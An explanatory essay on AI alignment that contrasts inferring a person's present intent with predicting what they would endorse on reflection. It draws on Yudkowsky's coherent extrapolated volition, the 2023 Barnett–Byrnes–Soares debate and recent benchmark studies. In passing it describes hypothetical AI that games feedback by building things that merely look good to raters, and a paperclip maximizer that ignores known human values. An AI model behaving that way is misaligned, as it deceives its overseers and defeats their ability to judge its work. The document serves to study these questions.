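# Why inferring present intent is not the same as modeling reflective endorsement

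## What a person wants now and what they would endorse on reflection

AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, uses at least two notions of what people want. *Present intent* is what a person wants and means when they make a request, including what they leave unsaid. *Reflective endorsement* is what the same person would approve of after more information, thought and discussion of a specified kind. For example, someone who asks an assistant for the cheapest flight to Lisbon intends to fly on a day when they can travel, even if they don't say so. But the assistant can't tell from the request whether they would still want to fly after a month of reading about aviation and the climate and arguing about it with friends, which is a question about reflective endorsement.

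Language models have become good at inferring present intent, but some proposals for much more powerful AI depend on reflective endorsement instead. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "what she really wants" can mean either.

*Claude's Constitution*, the January 2026 document that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, discusses present intent and reflective endorsement within a few paragraphs of each other. Anthropic first wants Claude to attend to a user's present intent, which includes their immediate desires, the goals behind them, and "background desiderata", the standards a user wouldn't think to mention. A programmer who asks for a bug fix presumably wants the rest of the program to work too, and wants the fix in the same programming language. A little later, Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks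 for a piece of code may be content never to learn how to write it, but probably not if they have said they want to improve their own skills. In ordinary cases like these, what a person wants now and what they would endorse on reflection are so similar that nobody has to notice the change from one to the other.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the shift from present intent to reflective endorsement with two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred nevertheless wants box B.

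He describes in several ways what would be wrong with handing Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would predictably wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known it was in B, he would have chosen B.

Saying that Fred wanted the box with the diamond describes what he had in mind when he spoke, while saying that he would have chosen box B had he known better is a claim about what a hypothetical, better-informed Fred would choose. The distinction makes no practical difference here because both descriptions lead to the same box. Yudkowsky remarks that the better-informed Fred is so close to the real one that we skip the extrapolation and just say "Fred wants box B".

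Yudkowsky then asks Fred a harder question: what should the code of a Friendly AI look like? (Friendly AI was his name for an extremely powerful AI that is reliably good for people.) Fred is now a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and learning one missing fact would not be enough for him to answer. He would need to learn whole disciplines, find answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps have a better brain. This education would take years, and Yudkowsky expects that the different Freds it might produce would write different AIs. Fred's present wishes do rule out some designs. He would not want an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip. But we can no longer say what Fred wants the code to be without extrapolating.

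### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky introduced three measures to describe how far an extrapolation has gone, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them. One of them, *distance*, covers both how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were.

| Distance | What the present person would make of the wish | Yudkowsky's example |
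|---|---|---|
| Ground zero | It is their actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | They would readily agree once someone explained it | Fred "wants" box B |
| Medium | They would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious | Fred, who has decided to kill Steve, would repudiate the decision |
| Long | They would find it blankly incomprehensible | Remote future selves attach a huge value to cheesecake |

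In the medium case, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred actually hates Steve and that this reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that will strengthen over the years. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

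Unlike the case of the boxes, that verdict requires reading Fred's motives, predicting how his character will develop, and judging that his hope of becoming a better person should count for more than the hatred he feels now. Yudkowsky also suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would treat Fred's regret over Steve as short-distance, like his regret over the wrong box. If so, distance depends partly on which kinds of change people are used to.

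*Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. You might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown, or too hard to compute. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you were given it but would complain indignantly if you were denied it. Neither is the same as distance. Even a short extrapolation, such as whether you will want a banana tomorrow, can have a lot of spread, and extrapolating further can reduce it. Yudkowsky imagines someone torn between living in Detroit and living in Salt Lake City who would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

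Present intent sits at ground zero and the short end of this scale, and reflective endorsement covers the rest. The border between them is not sharp. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, part of an online reference work on alignment that Yudkowsky helped write, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice. The refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring that. Arbital treats this as a small extrapolation of your friend's volition, but most people would call it understanding the request. The page's next example is a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be dissuaded by a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Interpreting the request more carefully would not reveal that change of mind, because the person sincerely wants revenge and everyone already understands that.

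Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* covers the same distinction with a ranking of abilities for an AI that carries out tasks. At the level called "Do What I Know I Mean", the AI models the user's psychology well enough to guess that someone who asks it to cure a patient's cancer wants the patient to be healthier. At the next level, "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", it notices when further knowledge might change the user's mind. The hierarchy recommends that the AI warn the user rather than act on this guess, unless people trust its model of the user a great deal. The top level is extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be.

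Checking a guess also gets harder as distance grows. At short distance, you can tell Fred where the diamond is and see whether he agrees, which he readily will by the definition of short distance. At medium distance, Fred would need to be educated before he could judge the guess, and at long distance, the guess can't be explained to him.

### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI act on humankind's extrapolated volitions where they agree. He summarized it in one sentence, which he admitted was poetic, and then explained each clause.

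The first four clauses describe what happens to each person. "Knew more" covers the diamond example, in which we correct Fred's facts and see what he asks for. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, you might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought you would have found and preferred a way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. "Were more the people we wished we were" covers the example of Fred and Steve. "Had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation should include other people, because someone who made all their decisions alone in a padded cell would become a different person than if they had had company.

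The next two clauses govern what the AI may do with the results. The extrapolation may diverge because humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, and the AI should then leave the options open. When wishes conflict, the AI should weigh them by strength and clarity as well as by number, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone, however far their wishes are extrapolated, might want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and take no action on pizza toppings.

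The last two clauses apply the process to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that each person's view determines which of their desires should count. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

Agreement among billions of people is a large problem, but this section concerns an earlier one. Before anyone can combine extrapolated wishes, there has to be a fact about what one person would endorse on reflection, and some way to estimate it.

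### Why the procedure has to be part of the question

It helps to write reflective endorsement as a function:

*R*(*p*, *q*, *I*)

Here *p* is a person, *q* is a question put to them, and *I* is an *idealization procedure*, the specified process of learning and thinking whose result is treated as the person's reflective view. The value of *R* is the answer that *p* would give to *q* after going through *I* or, if more than one answer is possible, a set of possible answers with a probability for each. Defining present intent requires a person, a request and its circumstances, but not *I*.

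When *p* is Fred and *q* is "should Steve die?", the answer depends on *I*. If *I* consists of telling Fred which box has the diamond in it, the answer is still yes. If *I* consists of letting his hatred fade in the way he hopes it will, the answer is no. The question of what Fred would think "on reflection" is therefore incomplete rather than hard when *I* is left unspecified, like asking how tall a child will be without saying at what age.

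Yudkowsky's examples of *I* differ widely. He mentions extrapolating a person by inserting new knowledge into their mind, having them think for a year, or seeing what their opinion would be after fifty years of growing up. These may not produce the same answer. A procedure can also be precise and still fail to extrapolate the person. Yudkowsky points out that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition.

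So a usable *I* has to specify which facts the person learns, how long they think, who they talk to and which of their own impulses they can overrule. It also has to distinguish good arguments from things that merely change minds. Arbital describes the possibility of rotating spiral patterns that effectively hack a human brain, and a procedure that allowed those would not measure anyone's considered view. The later account of CEV acknowledges that even "know more" is a complicated and value-laden term. Letting people choose their own procedure, as the last clauses of CEV do, only postpones the difficulty, since something has to work out what they would choose. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum and that the programmers must supply a first procedure that is well defined as engineering. People disagree about which procedure that should be and whether the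 reasonable candidates would give the same results.

### What a language model learns from

In 2004, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that worked from a readout of Fred's brain, or at least an approximate model of his mind. Today's language models learn mostly from text. A language model is a neural network, a large web of connections with adjustable strengths. In *pre-training*, developers have it predict each word, or piece of a word, in a text from the ones before. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the connections so that it would have done a little better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training runs through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the network forms internal representations that nobody wrote in by hand.

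To the extent that these represent people, things and events, they make up a *learned world model*. Prediction would favor such a model because, for example, a system that keeps track of what each character in a novel wants can more easily guess the next line of a quarrel.

*Post-training* then turns the predictor into something useful. Developers train it further on selected examples and with human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training rewards the kinds they prefer. For mathematics and computer code, developers can reward correct results directly because they can check them.

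That last method depends on *ground truth*, an observed correct answer to score a prediction against. Pre-training has plenty of it, since the text shows which word came next. Present intent mostly has it too, because the user can say "no, I meant the other file". For *R*(*p*, *q*, *I*), the ground truth would be the answer of a person who had actually gone through *I*. Researchers can put real people through a modest *I*, such as a weekend of briefing and discussion, and ask them, but they cannot do this for anything like the process in CEV. As Arbital acknowledges, we cannot run that extrapolation, so we remain uncertain about what it would output.

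### Predicting an endorsement and acting on it

Whether an AI can predict what people would endorse is a separate question from whether it would act on that prediction, though discussions of this subject often conflate the two. A confidence trickster, for example, needs an excellent model of what the victim wants but uses it to exploit them. Alignment writers make the same point with the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could be entirely right about what humans would approve of after long thought and still go on making paperclips, and in Arbital's account this would involve no error of reasoning. Anthropic likewise lists harmful values and limited knowledge as separate reasons why a model might behave badly.

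An AI built only to serve Fred's volition would still harm him if it wrongly extrapolated what he would want on reflection.

This distinction matters when interpreting evidence. When a chatbot handles an ambiguous request well, that is good evidence that it can infer what the user wants now and act on it, but it leaves open whether the chatbot could predict what the user would think after a year's study. The argument over what the grasp of human wishes shown by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, implied for alignment was partly about which of these abilities anyone had doubted. The question here is only whether an AI can predict what Fred would endorse. Even an AI with the best possible motives would have to work that out.

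## The view that reading intent well is most of the task

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a programmer who wanted a machine to promote happiness would first have to define happiness in terms a programming language contains. He thought it was hopeless to write out any plausible human value this way. A language model doesn't need such a definition, because it has learned the word from how people use it, and anyone can ask it in plain English whether a certain life sounds happy.

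AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that this change should make people more optimistic about one part of alignment. He addressed the argument to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and his colleagues had warned for years that alignment would be very hard.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett starts from what MIRI's researchers called the value identification problem, which is to pick out valuable outcomes for an advanced AI. Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates it with a machine that grants wishes literally. Your mother is in a burning building, you wish for her to be further from its center, and the machine throws her out. You also wanted her alive and unburned, but a full list of such conditions would be enormously long. Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of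 a human would be "no easy task".

GPT-4 generally gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and it mostly did what people meant by their instructions rather than what they literally said. Barnett judged that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, at least in text.

He then distinguished having a model of human values from having one that other people can use, since an AI might understand what humans value but lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 answers when asked, so a developer could describe an outcome to a successor of GPT-4, ask how good it is, and treat the reply as a score. Scoring outcomes this way would provide a *value function*, a rule that assigns a value to any outcome. Barnett concluded that an adequate value function, meaning one about as good as human judgment, was within reach.

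Developers could use such scores to train a second AI. Barnett gave this general strategy a better than even chance of producing a safe AI of roughly human ability, but it assumes that someone also finds a way to make the second AI pursue what the scores reward. He repeatedly said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values. He also expected problems because a very capable AI might exploit flaws in a human-level score. Yudkowsky replied that predicting human values had never been the hard part. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the two sides meant different things by "human values".

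### How good the judgments have to be

An AI with great power over the world might need much better judgment than the average person, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) seems to require such judgment. Barnett gave two answers to this objection.

One argument for this view is that the older essays set a lower standard. In the essay on wishes, Yudkowsky wrote of all the judgments "you would make" and argued that some finite message could describe them, because a brain is finite. Barnett takes these to be judgments that an ordinary person's brain already contains, rather than an ideal that ordinary people can only partly reach. The essay's example of rescuing your mother from a fire supports him, since nobody needs long study to want her unburned. "Would" does make the judgments hypothetical, but only because you haven't yet considered every possible rescue. You would still judge each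 new case by your current standards, not by standards you might later adopt.

Barnett's other answer is that CEV was an aspiration in case people solved every part of alignment, not the minimum for avoiding extinction. Yudkowsky himself has written that when he calls alignment lethally difficult, he is asking only for an AI that does not almost certainly kill everyone, not for perfect agreement with human values or an AI that can settle moral dilemmas. Barnett also noticed that Yudkowsky would rather see people enhance human intelligence, or upload alignment researchers into computers, than build an AI from scratch. Those enhanced researchers would start with ordinary human morals, and if that is acceptable, it is hard to see why an AI should need superhuman moral judgment. One critic answered that moral skill doesn't transfer so easily between roles. A good neighbor may make a bad judge,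 and humans have had almost no practice at being responsible for a whole world.

Yudkowsky recommended that developers first build AI limited to particular tasks and leave AI that acts on its own view of the good until later. A task-limited system would need to know even less about human values, only what bears on its task and its side effects. To cure a patient's cancer safely, it has to know that she wants to be alive and healthy afterwards, but not what she would think of her life after fifty more years of maturing. Barnett counted GPT-4's ability to do what people mean, ask about ambiguities and finish limited tasks safely as substantial progress toward this kind of AI.

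These are good arguments for building AI that doesn't depend on reflective endorsement, but they aren't evidence that a model could predict what a person would endorse on reflection. Someone could accept all of them and still think that GPT-4 cannot predict what Fred would conclude after ten years of moral philosophy.

Barnett came closer to that question in an exchange with Soares. He asked for an example of moral reflection or value specification that humans can do and models would not be able to match by, say, 2028. Soares allowed that sufficiently careful people can indirectly identify what is worth pursuing, by describing a process that would find it, and Barnett saw no reason why a future model couldn't do the same. Soares then proposed training a model only on pre-1990 text, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it comes up with something like CEV.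 He said this would test the relevant ability only tangentially. A model that passed would have shown an impressive ability to invent an idealization procedure, but not an ability to predict where that procedure leads a particular person.

### From correcting Fred's beliefs to changing his mind

A stronger reason to connect the two abilities is that no clear line separates them. An assistant that hands Fred box B is already acting on what Fred would choose if he were better informed.

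Fred asks for what would best satisfy his preferences if his beliefs about the world were true, but a helpful assistant gives him what best satisfies them given how the world really is. So understanding requests already involves a small extrapolation, and language models do it all the time. For example, someone who asks for a train to an airport that has closed wants to know about the closure.

From there, the argument moves away from present intent in small steps. If a model can tell Fred about a fact he has missed, it can probably tell him about a consequence he hasn't worked out. If it can do that, it can probably notice when two of his aims conflict and guess which one he would give up after five minutes' thought. Even a very long reflection consists of short episodes, such as reading a chapter, hearing an objection or sleeping on a decision. A model that could predict how one episode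 would slightly change Fred could start from the changed Fred and predict the effect of the next. On this view, predicting reflective endorsement requires only repeated use of an ability that models already have.

But small errors can accumulate. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. After 20 steps, it would be right about 36% of the time, and after 50 steps about 8%. This may be too pessimistic, because people who reflect in different ways sometimes reach the same conclusion, as in Yudkowsky's example of a person who would predictably move to Australia. In such cases a mistaken step does little harm, but it's hard to know in advance which questions are like that.

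The steps also differ in kind. In the case of the boxes, *u* stays fixed and the assistant needs to know only where the diamond is. When Fred gives up the idea of killing Steve, *u* changes. To predict this, an assistant must know how Fred responds to shame, argument and the company of other people, and it gets little practice at that from booking trains or fixing code. The distinction isn't perfectly clean, since facts can change what people value, as when somebody visits a slaughterhouse and stops eating meat. Still, most everyday help doesn't change the person's aims.

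Feedback stops being available at about the same point, since Fred can confirm today that he wanted box B but not what he would think after his hatred has faded. The continuity argument is therefore convincing for corrections that a person would accept as soon as they heard them. For other corrections, it gives a reason to think that prediction is possible, but not that existing models can do it.

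### Filling in what a request leaves out

Even at the short end of the scale, models are less reliable than Barnett's description suggests, at least when they act on a request instead of just answering it. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests with unstated requirements, using a simulated iPhone. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The user doesn't mention that the phone should switch to mono sound so that both people hear everything, or that its balance setting favors one ear. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios.

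That number overstates the problem. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the easy requests are missing. They also didn't let the models ask questions, and OpenAI has released more capable models since. In the partial failures they examined, models often hadn't checked the calendar or settings that would have revealed what the user needed, so the problem was more poor investigation than poor understanding of people.

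More recently, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks for *AM-Bench* and removed different parts of the instructions or made them vague. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, in each of four *harnesses*, the software that feeds a model information and lets it use tools. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking any of its restrictions.

| What the agent was told | Success rate |
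|---|---|
| Everything | 76.5% |
| A vague goal | 25.0% |
| No stated goal | 12.5% |
| Vague restrictions | 33.7% |
| No stated restrictions | 0.0% |

Agents cannot fill some of these gaps by inference. In one task, the agent receives a file and no indication of what to do with it, so even a human contractor would have to ask. Agents asked for clarification in only about 8% to 11% of underspecified runs in three of the harnesses, and in 27% in the fourth. Huang and colleagues did not answer these questions, but they estimated the effect of answering by substituting results from the same agent's runs with full instructions. They estimated that answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing, because agents rarely asked what they were forbidden to do.

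*π-Bench* (2026), another test of assistants, counts a hidden intent as recoverable if the assistant can infer it from earlier sessions or files, or get it by asking a focused question. Fred's case involves a gap in reflection instead, and his eventual view of Steve isn't recoverable in this sense. It isn't in his files, and if you ask him, he will sincerely tell you that Steve should die.

### Predicting the average judgment

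Barnett's claim that models judge about as well as an average person has held up better. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had 555 Americans each rate 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and asked GPT-4.5 to estimate each scenario's average rating. Its estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to those averages overall than any single participant's ratings. In a second round, GPT-5 came closer than 97.8% of participants.

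The comparison somewhat favors the models, because they were estimating the average while the participants were giving their own opinions. A participant who thinks it's fine to sing on a bus counts as inaccurate, though they may know exactly what other people think. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness are largely reporting a shared norm, which seems fair for belching in church but would be much less so for abortion. The models also made some strange mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted that Americans would rate reading in church at 2.7, but they rated it at 6.4, perhaps because the respondents were thinking of Bibles and hymnals.

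Good results for one country don't guarantee good results elsewhere. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) bases the finding in its title on ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. A value function that reproduces the American average would be wrong about many people's present judgments, even without considering how those people might change.

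### Choosing between two lives

Extrapolated volition is about much bigger choices than small matters of etiquette. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, the economists Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested a weightier kind of judgment. They wrote 28 short life stories covering a person's work, family, friendships, hobbies and death, and varied details such as income and age at death. They showed Americans two stories at a time and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The sample, weighted to resemble the adult population, had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were public, so it can't have learned the answers from a published paper.

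Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (a correlation of 0.33) and about 68% of the time when it reasoned first (0.36). The model's choice therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 knew the participants better than other people did. A second person's choice is a poor predictor partly because people are inconsistent. When Abdel Haq and colleagues showed participants the same pair four weeks later, the participants made the same choice only 74% of the time. From these figures, the researchers estimated that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time, and that on an average pair 80% of people truly prefer the same life. By the same estimates, GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of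 pairs when answering immediately and 92% when reasoning, though the margins of error are wide.

Under their model, a predictor that always knew the majority's true preference would agree with a randomly chosen person about 71% of the time. One that knew each person's own true preference would agree about 85% of the time, falling short of 100% only because people's answers are partly random. GPT-5.4 is already close to 71%, so most of the remaining improvement would have to come from knowing individual preferences.

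Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to supply that knowledge. They gave the model each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the person's answers to eight questions about their attitudes to topics such as money, work, risk and long life. Neither version helped much. They conclude that whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals "lies beyond what we can establish".

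Their results also suggest that a model that reasons for longer about a person isn't necessarily predicting what that person would choose after thinking for longer. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it predicted choices slightly better but matched people's trade-offs between good things less well. It gave a long life, relative to income, more than twice the weight that people did, compared with about 1.5 times when it answered immediately.

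### Typical people and unusual people

It is easy to miss the difference between knowing the majority and knowing the individual when a study reports only average error. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person would. They compared the models' scores for five traits, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the people's own scores.

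When GPT-4, the model in Barnett's argument, answered one question at a time, its average error on openness to experience was 0.50, against 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population sample. Its error was still only 0.58 without seeing any posts, so most of its advantage came from general expectations about people. The error also varied widely between people, averaging about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the group and about 1.1 for the least open quarter, for whom the random draws did better. GPT-4 tended to describe people as fairly open, which was accurate for most of the group.

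Di Cursi and colleagues conclude that low average error does not show that a model has captured the individual. Their evidence about what models can do is weaker, since GPT-4 is old, the other three models were small, and the posts averaged only 867 words per person. A current model with years of someone's email might do far better, but low average error would still not show that it had captured that person. This matters for extrapolated volition, which begins with each person's own wishes. A system that treats everyone as typical would misjudge most of the people whose views are unusual, and nobody would notice from its average score.

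### What counted as the right answer

None of these studies had participants learn something new and think it over before giving the answer the model had to match, so the procedure *I* in *R*(*p*, *q*, *I*) was minimal. Participants in the study of life stories spent a median of 2.2 minutes on each pair, and those who returned four weeks later saw one of the same pairs again without any briefing or discussion in between. Participants in the personality study described themselves as they were. For the phone requests, the answer key was what an author and two other experts agreed a user would expect, and for the computer tasks it was the original instructions.

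People's present choices contain the results of earlier reflection. Someone who prefers a shorter life with close friends to a longer, lonelier one may have thought about it for decades. A model that predicts the choice may therefore have learned something about what people conclude when they reflect, but these studies can't separate the effects of reflection from those of habit, mood or bias.

They can even reward a model for copying people's biases. In the study of life stories, people's choices depended partly on which story came first. Hardly anyone would endorse choosing a life for that reason, yet a model that copied the bias exactly would score higher than one that ignored it. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether models recover people's preferences or reproduce biases that look like preferences.

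Suppose two models both predict present choices perfectly, but only one can also predict how people change their minds. They would get identical scores in every study described here. To tell them apart, researchers would need people who had deliberated, in particular those who changed their answer.

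## The view that the two are different quantities

Steven Byrnes argued in a comment under Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that people debating Barnett's claims about GPT-4 were using "human values" in two senses. He wrote that Barnett and most of the commenters meant what you get by asking people about their values, or about what they would do in different situations, while MIRI's researchers meant the output of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) or some similar idealized deliberation.

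Byrnes said you can get the first kind from GPT-4 or a random person, but the second requires someone or something to deliberate about morality and come up with new ideas and considerations. He thought this was about as hard as inventing new things in science and engineering, and so "way beyond GPT-4".

Present intent and reflective endorsement both fit the notation *R*(*p*, *q*, *I*). The procedure can be as short as asking Fred today or as long as CEV. The two are different quantities in the sense that you could know all of someone's answers under the short procedure and still not know their answers under the long one.

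Suppose Ann and Bill both think it is wrong to eat dogs and fine to eat pigs, and they agree on every other question about food they have been asked. A friend then convinces them both that pigs are as clever as dogs and suffer as much, so eating one can't be wrong if eating the other is fine. Ann gives up pork, while Bill decides that his objection to eating dogs was sentimental and drops it. A model that had perfectly learned their earlier answers about food would have had no reason to expect this difference, unless it also knew something about how each responds to arguments.

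Barnett accepted much of Byrnes's diagnosis. He agreed that the full problem, as Yudkowsky imagined it, would require specifying human values at the level of CEV, not just as well as an ordinary person could. But he claimed that AI limited to particular tasks needs much less. So they largely agreed that there are two quantities and disagreed mainly about which one developers need.

### Cases nobody has imagined

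Byrnes cites a 2008 passage as evidence that Yudkowsky had the second sense in mind. In it, Yudkowsky describes the real problem of Friendly AI as communicating the boundary of a category like "good" to a machine. He thought that neither giving the machine labelled examples to generalize from nor writing out a definition would work. He wrote that, compared with everything the future might contain, "we ourselves haven't imagined most of the borderline cases", and that we would need full-fledged moral arguments to settle them.

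The category "dead" illustrates his worry. In 1900, doctors could have labelled thousands of bodies as dead or alive with little disagreement. Then mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating in someone whose brain had permanently stopped working, and doctors, lawyers and philosophers had to argue about whether that person was dead. The labels from 1900 don't contain the answer, and more of them wouldn't have helped, because the doctors who supplied them didn't have one.

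Yudkowsky was writing about an AI that learns from examples people have labelled for it, but language models learn from much more than that. Their training data includes the argument over brain death as well as its outcome, and many other arguments in which people extended an old category to a new case. This gives them an advantage over the AI he described, and it helps directly with borderline cases that people have already argued about. Byrnes's comparison with invention applies to the remaining cases, where the model has to work out how an argument that nobody has had yet would go.

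Another of Barnett's critics thought the older writing had always set this higher standard. People in the field had described their work as "philosophy with a deadline", which would be a strange description if they thought existing philosophy was good enough.

### What Soares thought was hard

Nate Soares answered Barnett with an example of an easy question. Alice is in labor and needs to get to the hospital, but your car has a flat tire. What do you do? GPT-4 can tell you to call an ambulance, and Soares didn't find this surprising. He recalled that in late 2021 or early 2022, people from an AI company suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He had predicted that these would be no harder than other questions.

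Soares thought the hard part of specifying values was "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for". A concept is robust if the result would still be good after a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, pushed the world toward it as hard as possible. He didn't think answering ethical dilemmas as well as a typical human does would be enough to find such a concept.

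He recalled a thought experiment by Yudkowsky that shows why. An AI is unsure whether its objective is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. It can't tell from ordinary dilemmas, because people give a thumbs-up to the things they value. So it constructs something that looks good to people but isn't, and they rate it highly. The AI wrongly concludes that its objective is to get a thumbs-up. A model's good record on ordinary dilemmas likewise can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, since both predict it.

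Soares said this wasn't a demand for a superhuman ethicist. He thinks that what a person values about the distant future lies mostly in how they reflect, do philosophy and resolve their inner conflicts, not in a ready-made concept like their concept of a tree. He imagines copying someone's mind into a computer and letting a civilization of the copies think things through. Some people's copies might create a wonderful future, though he suspects most wouldn't. Either way, you couldn't predict the result from how the original person answers dilemmas today.

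Soares's claim is narrower than it may sound. He didn't say that a superintelligence would find it hard to learn what people would value on reflection. He also thought that choosing the right goal was less than a fifth of the alignment problem, and that most of the difficulty was in getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. But if he is right, a model's skill with everyday moral questions is little evidence of whether it could predict what Fred would endorse on reflection.

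### Putting a prediction of moral talk in charge

Yudkowsky raised a different objection in 2023, writing that no sane plan would take a language model's "predictive model of human discourse about morality" and put it in charge of a superintelligence. On his account, such a model has learned how people on the Internet answer questions about values.

There are at least two gaps between what people say publicly about morality and what they would endorse on reflection. Their public statements differ from their actual views, because people are often trying to impress or persuade somebody. Their actual views also differ from the ones they would hold after more thought. A model could learn to correct for the first gap, for example by comparing what people say with what they do, without getting any closer to correcting for the second.

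Yudkowsky would rather give a powerful AI goals such as *corrigibility* (a willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) and low impact on the world. He said these weren't in the training data because humans don't have those values. A commenter replied that they are, because humans write about them, and that corrigibility, for instance, is an elaboration of "make sure you keep doing what these people say".

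The commenter has a point, and it applies to reflection too. Models have been trained on a lot of writing about CEV and can explain it well. But an explanation of CEV doesn't include its output, just as an explanation of how elections work doesn't include the winner of the next one.

Another commenter thought that asking the model what a wiser version of Fred would say led back to the original problem, because somebody still has to specify what "wiser" means. People use words like "smarter" inconsistently, and they have hardly ever had to apply them to a person whose every mental ability had improved. Unless the developer specifies *I*, the model has to choose a meaning, and the developer has to hope that it chooses a good one.

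### Asking a model or phoning a stranger

One commenter summarized Barnett's argument as saying that human values may be complicated, but a line of code to call GPT and ask it what's good is very short. Barnett called this a reasonably accurate summary.

A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also very short. Nobody thinks that having telephones solves part of the alignment problem, and phoning a moral philosopher wouldn't help either. So GPT-4 justifies much more optimism only if there is a specific way to use it that does more than a phone call could.

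Barnett's defenders thought that consulting a language model inside the AI differs from phoning a person for advice. The person would be slower and less intelligent than the AI, wouldn't know the background to the decision, and couldn't take it all in if someone tried to explain it. A language model that is part of the AI would have none of these limits. Consulting it would be more like calling someone as smart as you who is plugged directly into your brain and shares your picture of the world.

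This is a good reply for present intent. An AI that makes thousands of decisions an hour can't phone Fred about each one, but a built-in model that knows the details could estimate what he would want.

This is only half a reply when the question is about reflective endorsement. Neither the stranger nor the philosopher has gone through *I*, so they can only report what they think now. Still, an idealization procedure is meant to provide context and speed, among other things, and these correspond roughly to "knew more" and "thought faster" in CEV. A fast model with all the relevant background might do the equivalent of a year's thinking in an afternoon, which no phone call could match. But the model would have done that thinking, and the developer wanted to know what Fred would think after a year.

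Someone else in the thread suggested, probably as a joke, that the line of code might end up asking GPT what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks is good. But the question "what's good?" does leave out both *p* and *I*.

### Now that AI can invent things

Byrnes made his comparison with invention in 2023, before AI systems proved major open theorems in mathematics in 2026. Such proofs usually need new ideas as well as long chains of argument.

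A system that is inventive in mathematics may not be equally inventive about morality, but at the end of 2026 it is hard to maintain that AI is far from producing new ideas and arguments. If a lack of inventiveness were the only obstacle to predicting reflective endorsement, Byrnes's objection would now be much weaker.

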